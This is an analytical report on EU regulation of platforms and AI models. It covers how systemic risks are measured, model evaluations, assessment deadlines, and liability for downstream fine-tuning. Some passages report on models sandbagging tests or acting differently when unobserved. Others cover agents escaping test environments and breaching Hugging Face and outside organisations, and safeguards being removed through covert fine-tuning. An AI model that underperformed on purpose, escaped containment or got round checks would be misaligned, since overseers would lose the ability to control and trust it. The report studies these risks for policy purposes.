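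The audience figures add up each account's subscribers, so a person who followed ten of the accounts is counted ten times. Reset did not have the data to work out how many different people there were. The figures also seem to include many people outside the EU, since some accounts posted in Russian and had readers in Russia. They therefore do not show that 165 million Europeans followed Kremlin propaganda.

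The severity judgement is harder to check because it has no scale. Reset accepts that severity cannot be measured absolutely and hopes that analysts will collect comparable cases over time. According to a critique in Tech Policy Press, political factors may affect such assessments because the European Commission, unlike the national regulators, is not independent. Few people would dispute the severity of state propaganda that incites violence, but a lawful post attacking EU sanctions would be much harder to judge. The Commission describes the study as one of many sources it can consider when it analyses the platforms' own assessments.

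The study gives firmer evidence about what the platforms did. When researchers reported posts in several Central and Eastern European languages that clearly broke a platform's rules, the platforms rarely reviewed and removed more than half of them. In early 2023, engagement with pro-Kremlin accounts rose by 36% on Twitter, which had lifted its restrictions on Kremlin-backed accounts, but fell by 20% on Facebook. This comparison makes Twitter's decision a plausible cause of the increase, though the study was not an experiment.

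Even changes in reach can be hard to explain. Average engagement with pro-Kremlin accounts on Instagram fell by 72% after the invasion. Reset thinks governments were the main cause, since the EU had imposed sanctions on Russian state media and Russia had blocked Instagram. But a company could present the fall as a success for its own measures.

### Why effects on elections and mental health are hard to attribute

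Reset measured only what happened on the platforms. It argues that people come to believe claims they see often, but it did not test whether the campaign changed anyone's opinion or vote.

Such a test would be difficult. People who follow pro-Kremlin channels probably had some sympathy for Russia already, so if they vote for pro-Russian parties more often than others do, the channels may have persuaded them or merely attracted them. They may also hear the same claims from politicians, television and friends. And nobody can rerun an election without the disinformation. A study that finds no effect is not very reassuring, because in an election decided by half a percentage point, a shift too small for an ordinary survey to detect could change the winner.

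It is also hard to tell whether a platform harms mental health. If teenagers who spend five hours a day on a social network are unhappier than those who spend one, the network may be making them unhappy, or unhappy teenagers may be spending more time on it. Trouble at home could also cause both the unhappiness and the heavy use. Any harm may take years to develop, by which time the platform will have changed its design many times.

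An experiment can separate some of these causes. A platform could turn off autoplay for a randomly chosen half of its teenage users and compare how late the two groups stay online. Platforms run such experiments all the time, and researchers have asked for the results, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). These results would be some of the best evidence available on whether a feature causes harm, but they would miss slow effects and effects that spread between users, such as when a teenager stays up because friends are still posting.

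### What researchers have obtained under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA is meant to give outsiders better evidence by letting researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. Researchers apply to the platform itself for public data, but for non-public data they need approval from the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland.

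So far researchers have obtained very little data. According to Bruns's report on a September 2026 keynote by Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, regulators had not yet approved any request for non-public data, and few researchers had succeeded by either route. Applicants for non-public data must belong to an academic institution, be free of commercial interests, meet strict security standards and apply separately for each platform. They also have to guess what data the platforms hold, because the data catalogues that platforms must provide are still superficial.

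There is also a dispute about what researchers may ask for. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, observes that the DSA never defines "data", so platforms can interpret it narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous totals. Such totals can hide harm. If teenagers saw posts promoting anorexia a million times in one month, the total would not show whether a million of them each saw one post or ten thousand each saw a hundred, a difference that matters a great deal.

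Platforms say the data is sensitive and that researchers may mishandle it. This concern is reasonable for private messages, but less convincing for data that, as Bruns notes, the platforms regularly sell to customers.

Researchers have lost some older sources of platform data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter ended free access to its research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, in 2024. An outside group would probably find Reset's study harder to repeat now, but the Commission can demand data directly from the platforms.

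### How testers examine a model

In the simplest tests of cybersecurity capability, a model has to exploit a single flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do 73% of its expert-level tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025. A real attack requires many such steps in a row, so testers also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into.

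Human uplift trials measure whether people do better with a model's help than without it. These trials matter most for biological weapons, where a person has to carry out the laboratory work. Even a model that can answer any textbook question may be of little use to someone with poor laboratory technique.

Red-teaming, the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires, shows how well a model's safeguards hold. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in its tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate is not the probability of stopping an attacker, who can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI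 also monitors accounts.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. It is the largest public trial of its kind. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

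The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
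|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making completion much less likely or more than twice as likely.

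Other measures suggest the models helped a little. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, though with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial also shows why written tests can mislead. Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, but when participants had to assemble DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

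The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into virologists. It is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, and it doesn't address how much a model might help a trained biologist. Such evidence is also hard to keep up to date. The trial took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published it six months after it ended, so a developer could not easily repeat it before every release.

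### Breaking into a simulated company

The evidence on hacking is much stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulation of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, this one contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

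*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model began on a computer with network access but no login details. It had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research department's main administrator account. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this objective. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the number of successful runs.

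| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this reliably, because a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

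It is less certain how well the models would do against a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models skip a stage of the attack. In other ways the test may have been harder than real life, since Zero Energy lacked the old, forgotten systems and the employees who click on malicious links that many companies have.

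Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level in two ways. One is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy result is fairly direct evidence of this, and AISI considers that it supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The other is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. The result provides less evidence of that, because Zero Energy is a single simulated network.

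Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that come closer, because they use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how often a model will succeed.

### From a test result to actual harm

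Even a perfect test of hacking ability would not predict the number of successful attacks, because that also depends on who wants to attack, which tools they choose and how quickly defenders repair their systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the British government's technology department (DSIT) and cyber agency (NCSC), cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

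Events in 2026 support this caution. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers were issuing security fixes at a record rate, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. However, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap, openly available models.

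Damage that attackers can do just as well with cheap models may not count as a systemic risk under the AI Act. The strongest evidence of actual harm may therefore concern attacks outside the Act's definition, while the evidence for a risk that clearly meets the definition comes from a simulation.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. On a test of ability, this matters mainly when the model fails. A model cannot fake breaking into a network, but it could do badly on purpose, and its score would then look like that of a model without the skill. Testers can try to draw out hidden abilities with better tools or extra training, but they cannot prove that none remain.

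The problem is worse for loss of control, because the danger depends on what a model would do as well as what it can do. A model that behaves well under observation might behave differently when unobserved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures skills that a model would need to escape human control, including copying itself to other computers and doing AI research, both in simplified form. High scores would be concerning, but they would not show that the model would use these skills against its developer's wishes.

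Some evidence comes from outside such tests. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents show that developers did not fully contain their models, but they are not evidence that any of the models would have resisted being shut down.

Tests for manipulation are also weak, as Vanschoren warned in the study for the Commission's science service. Researchers can run randomised trials of whether a conversation with a model shifts people's political opinions, but they can't ethically test large-scale manipulation on a real election. If such manipulation happened, investigators would have the same trouble separating its effects from other causes as they do with disinformation on a social network.

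### Which claims could a regulator check?

For both platforms and models, a regulator can check some parts of a company's risk assessment much better than others.

| Risk | What a regulator could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | How often a platform removes illegal posts that users report | How much illegal content nobody reports |
| Disinformation | How many people saw it, and whether a change in ranking reduced that number | Whether it changed votes |
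| Harm to teenagers' mental health | Whether a feature keeps them online longer or later at night | How much it contributes to illness over several years |
| Cyberattacks | Whether a model can break into a particular test network | How many real attacks would succeed |
| Biological weapons | Whether a model helps novices with harmless laboratory work | Whether it would help someone make a dangerous pathogen |
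| Harmful manipulation | Whether a model changes opinions in a trial | Its effect on a whole population |
| Loss of control | Whether a model has the necessary skills | Whether it would use them when nobody was watching |

The platform claims in the middle column can be checked only with the company's own data, including its experiments. A regulator with that data could tell whether a mitigation measure reduced exposure to harmful content, even without knowing how much harm the exposure had caused. This would often be enough to judge the measure, because a platform that says it has reduced a risk should at least be able to show that fewer people encounter it.

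With models, testers can find a danger before it hurts anyone. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy before OpenAI released the model, whereas Reset could only study propaganda that people had already seen. But the gravest harms that the AI Code specifies have not happened at scale, so researchers can't check the tests against past disasters. They know that Russian disinformation reached a very large audience, whatever its effect, but nobody knows how often a model that does well in a laboratory trial would lead to a biological attack.

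Cyberattacks are the easiest of the AI Code's four risks for a regulator to check. If a developer claims that its model cannot break into a well-defended network, one successful run would disprove this. Failed runs can make the claim more credible but cannot fully confirm it. For biological weapons, a regulator could check written test results quickly but would need a slow laboratory trial to learn what they mean in practice. For loss of control and large-scale manipulation, it would mostly have to judge whether the developer's reasoning was sound, because no current test is conclusive.

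## When must the risk assessment be done?

The DSA's deadlines for risk assessment are mostly set by the calendar, while the AI Act's depend on the stage a model has reached, from the planning of its training to its release and later changes. Deadlines partly determine how good the evidence can be, because a company that releases a new model every six weeks cannot run an eight-week laboratory trial on each one.

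### The DSA's yearly cycle

Under Article 33(6) of the DSA, a platform's extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its designation. The provider must complete its first risk assessment by that day and repeat it every year. It must also carry out an assessment before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

The deadline for new functions does the most to prevent harm, because it falls before users encounter the feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission opened proceedings over the missing assessment, and TikTok withdrew the rewards. According to *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement* (Sullivan, 2025), Meta was more careful, assessing its plan to move from professional fact-checking to user-written notes and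 sending the result to the Commission. But the DSA requires this assessment only for functions likely to have a critical impact, which it does not define, so a platform can avoid one by deciding that a feature is minor, until the Commission disagrees.

The first platforms had to finish their yearly assessments in late August 2023 but published them only in late November 2024, about 15 months later. Most of that delay came from the audit, because the first auditors had a year to do their work and the three months allowed for publication start only once the platform receives the audit report.

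This made it hard for outsiders to follow the early cases. In December 2023 the Commission suggested that X had not properly assessed risks to elections in different EU languages. Nobody outside X and the Commission could compare that criticism with X's assessment until almost a year later.

In November 2024 the Commission told platforms to publish the current year's assessment instead of the previous one. Some did, but others published only their 2023 assessments. Google added its 2024 reports later. If every platform complies, the delay falls to about three months. Sullivan welcomes the result but notes that the Commission used informal pressure to get those reports a year before the law required them.

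The first cycle is still long for a newly designated service. OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT's search function, for instance, is due by January 2027. If OpenAI and its auditor take all the time the law allows, the public will first read about the service's risks in spring 2028.

### The AI Act's deadlines

The first deadline is in Article 52, which requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the computing threshold. This period can begin before training does. The Act does not specify when a company "knows", which could be when it approves the budget or when it starts the training run. The Commission's *General FAQ* tells providers to notify "when developing" such a model, so a cautious company would do so by the start of training.

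Article 55 contains no dates for the risk assessment itself. The AI Code fills that gap for the companies that have signed it.

| What the provider must do | When | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it | Article 52 |
| Confirm its safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | AI Code |
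| Run lighter tests | At points during development and use that the company chooses and justifies | AI Code |
| Complete a full risk assessment | Before release | AI Code |
| Give the AI Office a model report | By release | AI Code |
| Update the report | When its conclusions no longer hold, and every six months for the company's most capable models | AI Code |
| Review the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it | AI Code |

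The lighter tests can be automatic. Samwald and colleagues suggest several ways to schedule them, such as after a set amount of training computation or when the company gives more people access to the model. These tests are useful because a dangerous ability can appear halfway through training, months before the full assessment is due. But two companies could choose very different schedules and both comply.

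A signatory may submit the model report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends a shorter interim report and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. Even a report submitted on time may arrive on the day the provider releases the model. Providers don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the Office will often be reading about a model that people are already using.

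If a company changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier conclusions about risk, it must reassess the model and update the report before it releases the change. The six-monthly update has exceptions, for instance if the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For Llama 3.1 405B, that deadline is three years after release. Most of the harm an old model is likely to cause may have happened by then.

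### What happens when releases are weeks apart?

By late 2026, leading developers were releasing new models every few weeks. A company releasing one every six weeks would release ten in the 15 months that passed between the first DSA assessments and their publication.

OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT's search function many times between two yearly risk assessments. The DSA also requires an assessment before a provider deploys a function likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. This rule could apply to each replacement, but the law does not specify whether a new model counts as a new function. It probably should if the model behaves very differently, such as by answering medical questions that the old one refused.

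The AI Act handles frequent releases better because its deadlines are tied to them. But it does not treat every release as a new model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, in the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which it first learns from vast amounts of data, and includes the provider's later work on it. A company that trains an existing model further to improve its coding therefore has a new version of the same model. It doesn't have to notify the Commission again, but it may have to update the model report.

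The AI Code also lets signatories reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. This is sensible when a company releases a slightly cheaper version of a model it has tested thoroughly. It is riskier when small improvements add up. If each of five releases is a little better at biology than the last, the company could justify relying on the first model's laboratory trial every time, although the fifth model might be much more capable than the first. The lighter tests are supposed to detect this, but they can do so only if they measure the ability that has changed.

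Because the Commission takes a broad view of what counts as a single model, a provider could argue that a version released in 2026 is the same model as one it sold before August 2025, and so has until August 2027 to comply. The Commission would presumably resist this argument, which would not help providers after that deadline.

### The escapes of summer 2026

A model can also do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own. The agent ran on two OpenAI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The agent escaped its test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That same summer, an Anthropic model under test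 gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

In an earlier escape, in May, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report on the May escape that the AI Act required. This implies that the Commission thinks at least some of the Act's duties apply to models under test. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer incidents, but lawyers dispute whether it has any power over them.

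### The case for exempting tests

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model until the model is on the market or in service. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as saying it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company has put into service.

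The structure of the Act supports Scannell's view. The Act is product law, as the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares, and its main concepts concern putting products on the market. Legislators also did not change the exemption when they amended other parts of Article 2 in the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That is only weak evidence that they wanted to keep it, because they adopted the amendment on 8 July, before the Hugging Face incident became public.

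### The case for duties during development

The Commission told Soares that the duties in Article 55 apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run to retirement. Its best support is the article's text, which requires providers to assess and mitigate risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Other parts of the Act also support this reading. A provider may have to notify the Commission before it has trained the model, and under Recital 114 it is expected to evaluate the model before release.

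Both articles can be given effect. A company that wants to sell a model must assess its risks before release, including those that arise during development, such as tampering with the training data. This duty does not necessarily allow the AI Office to intervene while the company is still testing. Similarly, a carmaker must crash-test a car before selling it, but the rules on selling cars don't govern what happens on the test track.

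If the duties depend on release, they don't cover models that never reach the market. Suppose a developer's model breaks into a hospital's network during a test, and the developer then scraps it. The developer would never have had to assess that model, whereas on the Commission's reading it had to do so from the beginning of training.

A Commission official took a narrower position, telling Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

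This would be a good rule, but it is hard to find in the Act. Article 2(8) depends on whether a model is on the market or in service, not on whether it has effects there. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it for the first time in the course of business, and a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

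### When the exemption might run out

The Commission would have a stronger case if the model being tested were a new version of one already on the market. The exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market, and the Commission's guidelines treat later versions as the same model. A company could therefore lose the exemption when testing an upgrade, but would keep it when testing a model from a new pre-training run. The guidelines do not bind the courts, though, and a judge might doubt that an unreleased version is already on the market.

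A company may also lose the exemption by using the model itself. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and argues that such use can trigger the Act. The argument runs as follows:

1. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
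2. Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
3. If staff in a European office use an unreleased model to write code, the model therefore counts as being on the market, and its provider has duties.

Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) does not extend that exemption to systemic-risk models, which supports Pistillo's conclusion. The main weakness in Pistillo's argument is that Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, mentions placing models on the market but not putting them into service, and a recital cannot add the missing words. The argument is also harder to apply if everyone who uses the model works in California, although Pistillo suggests that using the model's output in the EU might be enough for the Act to apply.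 Pistillo accepts that the question remains open.

Companies might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models they develop and use solely for scientific research. On Pistillo's narrow reading, the exemption could cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it, but probably not a general-purpose model that helps build the company's next product.

The Commission could therefore plausibly reach some unreleased models through their internal use, but the exemption probably still protects a company testing an entirely new model before anyone uses it for work. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further by signing the AI Code, which calls for risk assessment throughout development. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss at one company may also be a reason for others with similar models to review their frameworks early. But if the Act does not cover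 testing, the AI Office will struggle to enforce these commitments before release.

Legislators could close the gap by borrowing a condition from EU chemicals law, which Pistillo uses to interpret the research exemption. That law defines scientific research as work on small quantities "under controlled conditions", with measures to limit the exposure of people and the environment. If Article 2(8) had a similar condition, developers could still test dangerous abilities freely in a sealed environment, but would lose the exemption if they let the model reach outside systems.

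## Can a model's developer assess harm done through other companies' products?

The provider of a very large platform runs the service whose risks it assesses. If a dangerous post spreads, the provider can look up who posted it, how many people saw it and whether its own recommender system showed it to them. A model's developer often has much less information, because many people use the model through products that other companies built.

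### From the model to the user

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a systemic-risk model and teaches it to refuse help with dangerous viruses. A biotechnology company fine-tunes the model on ordinary laboratory protocols to improve its advice to technicians. Another firm builds the fine-tuned model into an app for laboratory staff and adds a tool for searching scientific papers. One of the app's users wants to grow a dangerous virus and asks for help in small, innocent-looking steps.

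The fine-tuning may already have weakened the model's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which training on common, harmless data did this by accident. The biotechnology company might never notice, since it did not mean to change what the model refuses and so had no particular reason to test for such a change.

If the app sends its users' questions to the developer's interface, the developer can see them. But they arrive under the app maker's account, among thousands of routine ones, and the developer may be unable to tell which came from the same person. The app maker can see the whole conversation but may employ nobody who would recognise what the steps could achieve together. The biotechnology company knows what data it added, but not how the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

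The developer may see even less if it sells the model through another company's cloud service. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the AI Act barely considers these intermediaries, although they could be very useful for monitoring risks. If the biotechnology company downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the app runs on those, the developer sees nothing.

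### What the companies must tell each other

The developer's legal duty extends to uses of its model that it cannot see. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's use, with no exception for use in another company's product.

Under *Article 53* of the AI Act, the developer must give downstream providers documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. *Annex XII* sets the minimum content, which includes:

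- the tasks the model is meant for and the rules on acceptable use
- its architecture, number of parameters, and types of input and output
- how it works with other software, and what a company needs in order to build it into a product
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

The list does not include the results of tests for dangerous abilities, although the developer must include its test results in the separate documentation that the AI Office can request. A developer that followed the annex item by item would not have warned the biotechnology company about how easily the model's safeguards break, even though one could argue that nobody understands a model's limitations without knowing this.

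Very little information has to travel the other way. As Meyers and colleagues explain, companies that build or use AI systems have no duty to tell the model's provider about a serious incident. The provider of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents to the authorities, but it has no specific duty to warn other companies that use the same model. If the developer learned that fine-tuning on protocols had weakened its model's refusals, it could tell the AI Office without warning the companies behind a dozen similar apps. A duty to warn them would be easy to meet, at least where the developer knows who its customers are.

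The rules for high-risk AI systems are better in this respect, because a company that uses such a system must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident. But those rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and a laboratory assistant is probably not a high-risk system. The assistant's maker would still have to inform a national authority if it had reason to believe that the assistant endangered health or safety.

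### When does a modifier become a provider?

The biotechnology company changed the model, so it might seem fair to make it responsible for the new version. The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies another's model takes on this responsibility. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training computation for the modification as an indication of such a change.

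Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the number of parameters, so under the rule of six the company crosses the threshold only if it trained the model on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 5.2 trillion tokens. If the biotechnology company's protocols came to 100 million tokens, it would need 52,000 times as much text to reach the threshold.

A company that does not know and cannot estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold instead (about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP). For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this is equivalent to training on almost 1.4 trillion tokens. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

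A company whose modification is large enough to meet the threshold must notify the Commission and fulfil all the duties in Article 55 for the modified model. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

But a cheap modification can still matter a great deal. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study of ways to improve a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Other researchers have removed models' safeguards at low cost while largely preserving their abilities.

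The guidelines leave some room for such cases, because the computing figure is only an indication. In its narrower FAQ, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. An official could therefore cite the guidelines to treat a dangerous modification that used little computing power as a new model, and the company could cite the FAQ in response, but neither document binds a court.

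It may also be unclear who modified the model. Many customers fine-tune a model by uploading data through the developer's interface, while the developer keeps the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor, so the developer could count as the modifier. That would be sensible, because the developer can test the fine-tuned version before the customer uses it, but it would not be a complete safeguard. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface to follow harmful instructions, and got past the checks on their data.

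The original developer therefore remains the only company with Article 55 duties for most modified versions. This is reasonable where the danger is a loss of safeguards, since a developer can test for that by fine-tuning its own model. It is less reasonable where a new ability comes from a customer's unpublished data, which the developer may never have seen.

### What the AI Code adds

Under the AI Code, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, signatories must test a model the way they expect people to use it, including with the tools and other software around it. To predict that use, a signatory considers the products it plans for the model and the products it knows companies have built on similar models. A developer that knows of other laboratory apps should therefore test its model with a tool for searching papers. Its testers must also be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as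 the people likely to misuse it.

CSET, an American research centre, notes that signatories must also consider sources of risk other than capabilities, such as how closely people oversee the model (CSET, 2025). This makes the assessment broader than one might expect from the Act's definition of systemic risk. But the developer still has to imagine most of the other companies' products, because they may not exist when it first assesses the risks.

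Signatories of the AI Code must monitor their models after release, including in their own products, so OpenAI must monitor its models in ChatGPT. For other companies' products, the Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, searching public forums for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must also tell downstream companies and users about any channels for reporting incidents directly, but the Code can't compel an app maker that hasn't signed it to use those channels.

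Because of this weakness, the deadlines for reporting incidents may never start to run. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, or has good reason to suspect it, which may not happen if the laboratory app's maker tells nobody. Once the period starts, the signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

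Signatories can partly make up for what they don't see by learning from incidents at companies with similar models. This could help a great deal with problems the models share, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may well work on another's.

The AI Code also lets a signatory skip some duties, including outside testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the signatory must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The reference model must normally have completed a full assessment, but one released before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without it.

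This shortcut is reasonable for assessing what a model can do, but risky for assessing how it will be used. A new model could have the same scores as its predecessor but cost a tenth as much to run, and end up in many more apps, some without safeguards. A careful company would treat that wider use as a different way to cause harm, but one in a hurry might look only at the benchmarks.

### Is the model the right thing to assess?

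Hacker and colleagues report an objection from earlier scholarship that the AI Act assesses systemic risk in the model, while many harms arise in the system or application. Their own examples include predictive policing, where software that learned from biased records can send more officers to neighbourhoods that the police already watched too closely. The harm depends on the police force's data and on what officers do with the predictions, and a developer could test the underlying model without learning about either.

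The AI Act's preamble partly recognizes the difficulty of assessing harm done through other companies' products. According to Recital 111, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Chapter V*, a model's full capabilities may become clearer after its release or when companies start using it. Meyers and colleagues write that much of the risk from AI agents depends on how people deploy them.

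A good reply to this objection is that training builds some hazards into a model that a small firm cannot remove later. The laboratory app's maker could block certain words or questions, but it could not take the knowledge of virology out of the model. The developer could have left the most dangerous papers out of the training data, which would have protected every app at once. Developers of large models also tend to have more money and expertise. If regulators relied on app makers instead, thousands of small firms would each have to test for the same dangerous abilities, and a single careless firm might cause a disaster.

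The reply is persuasive for biological weapons and hacking, where most of the danger comes from the model's ability itself. It is much less persuasive for predictive policing or biased hiring, where the same model can be harmless in one product and harmful in another. The AI Act has separate rules for many of those products. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, explains that a company whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new provider and take on a provider's duties. It warns that this is harder to apply to general-purpose and agentic systems, because their intended purpose can be difficult to identify.

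The objection is therefore weaker against the AI Act as a whole than against Article 55 alone. It remains strong for products like the laboratory app. The danger in such products comes partly from the model and partly from what two other companies did to it, and the high-risk rules probably do not cover these products.

It is hard to know how much harm such products have caused. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found that verifiable cases of harm by companies or people who had modified a model were "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm, and because news reports rarely examine whether anyone had modified the underlying model. That is plausible, but the cases would also be scarce if most modifications were harmless.

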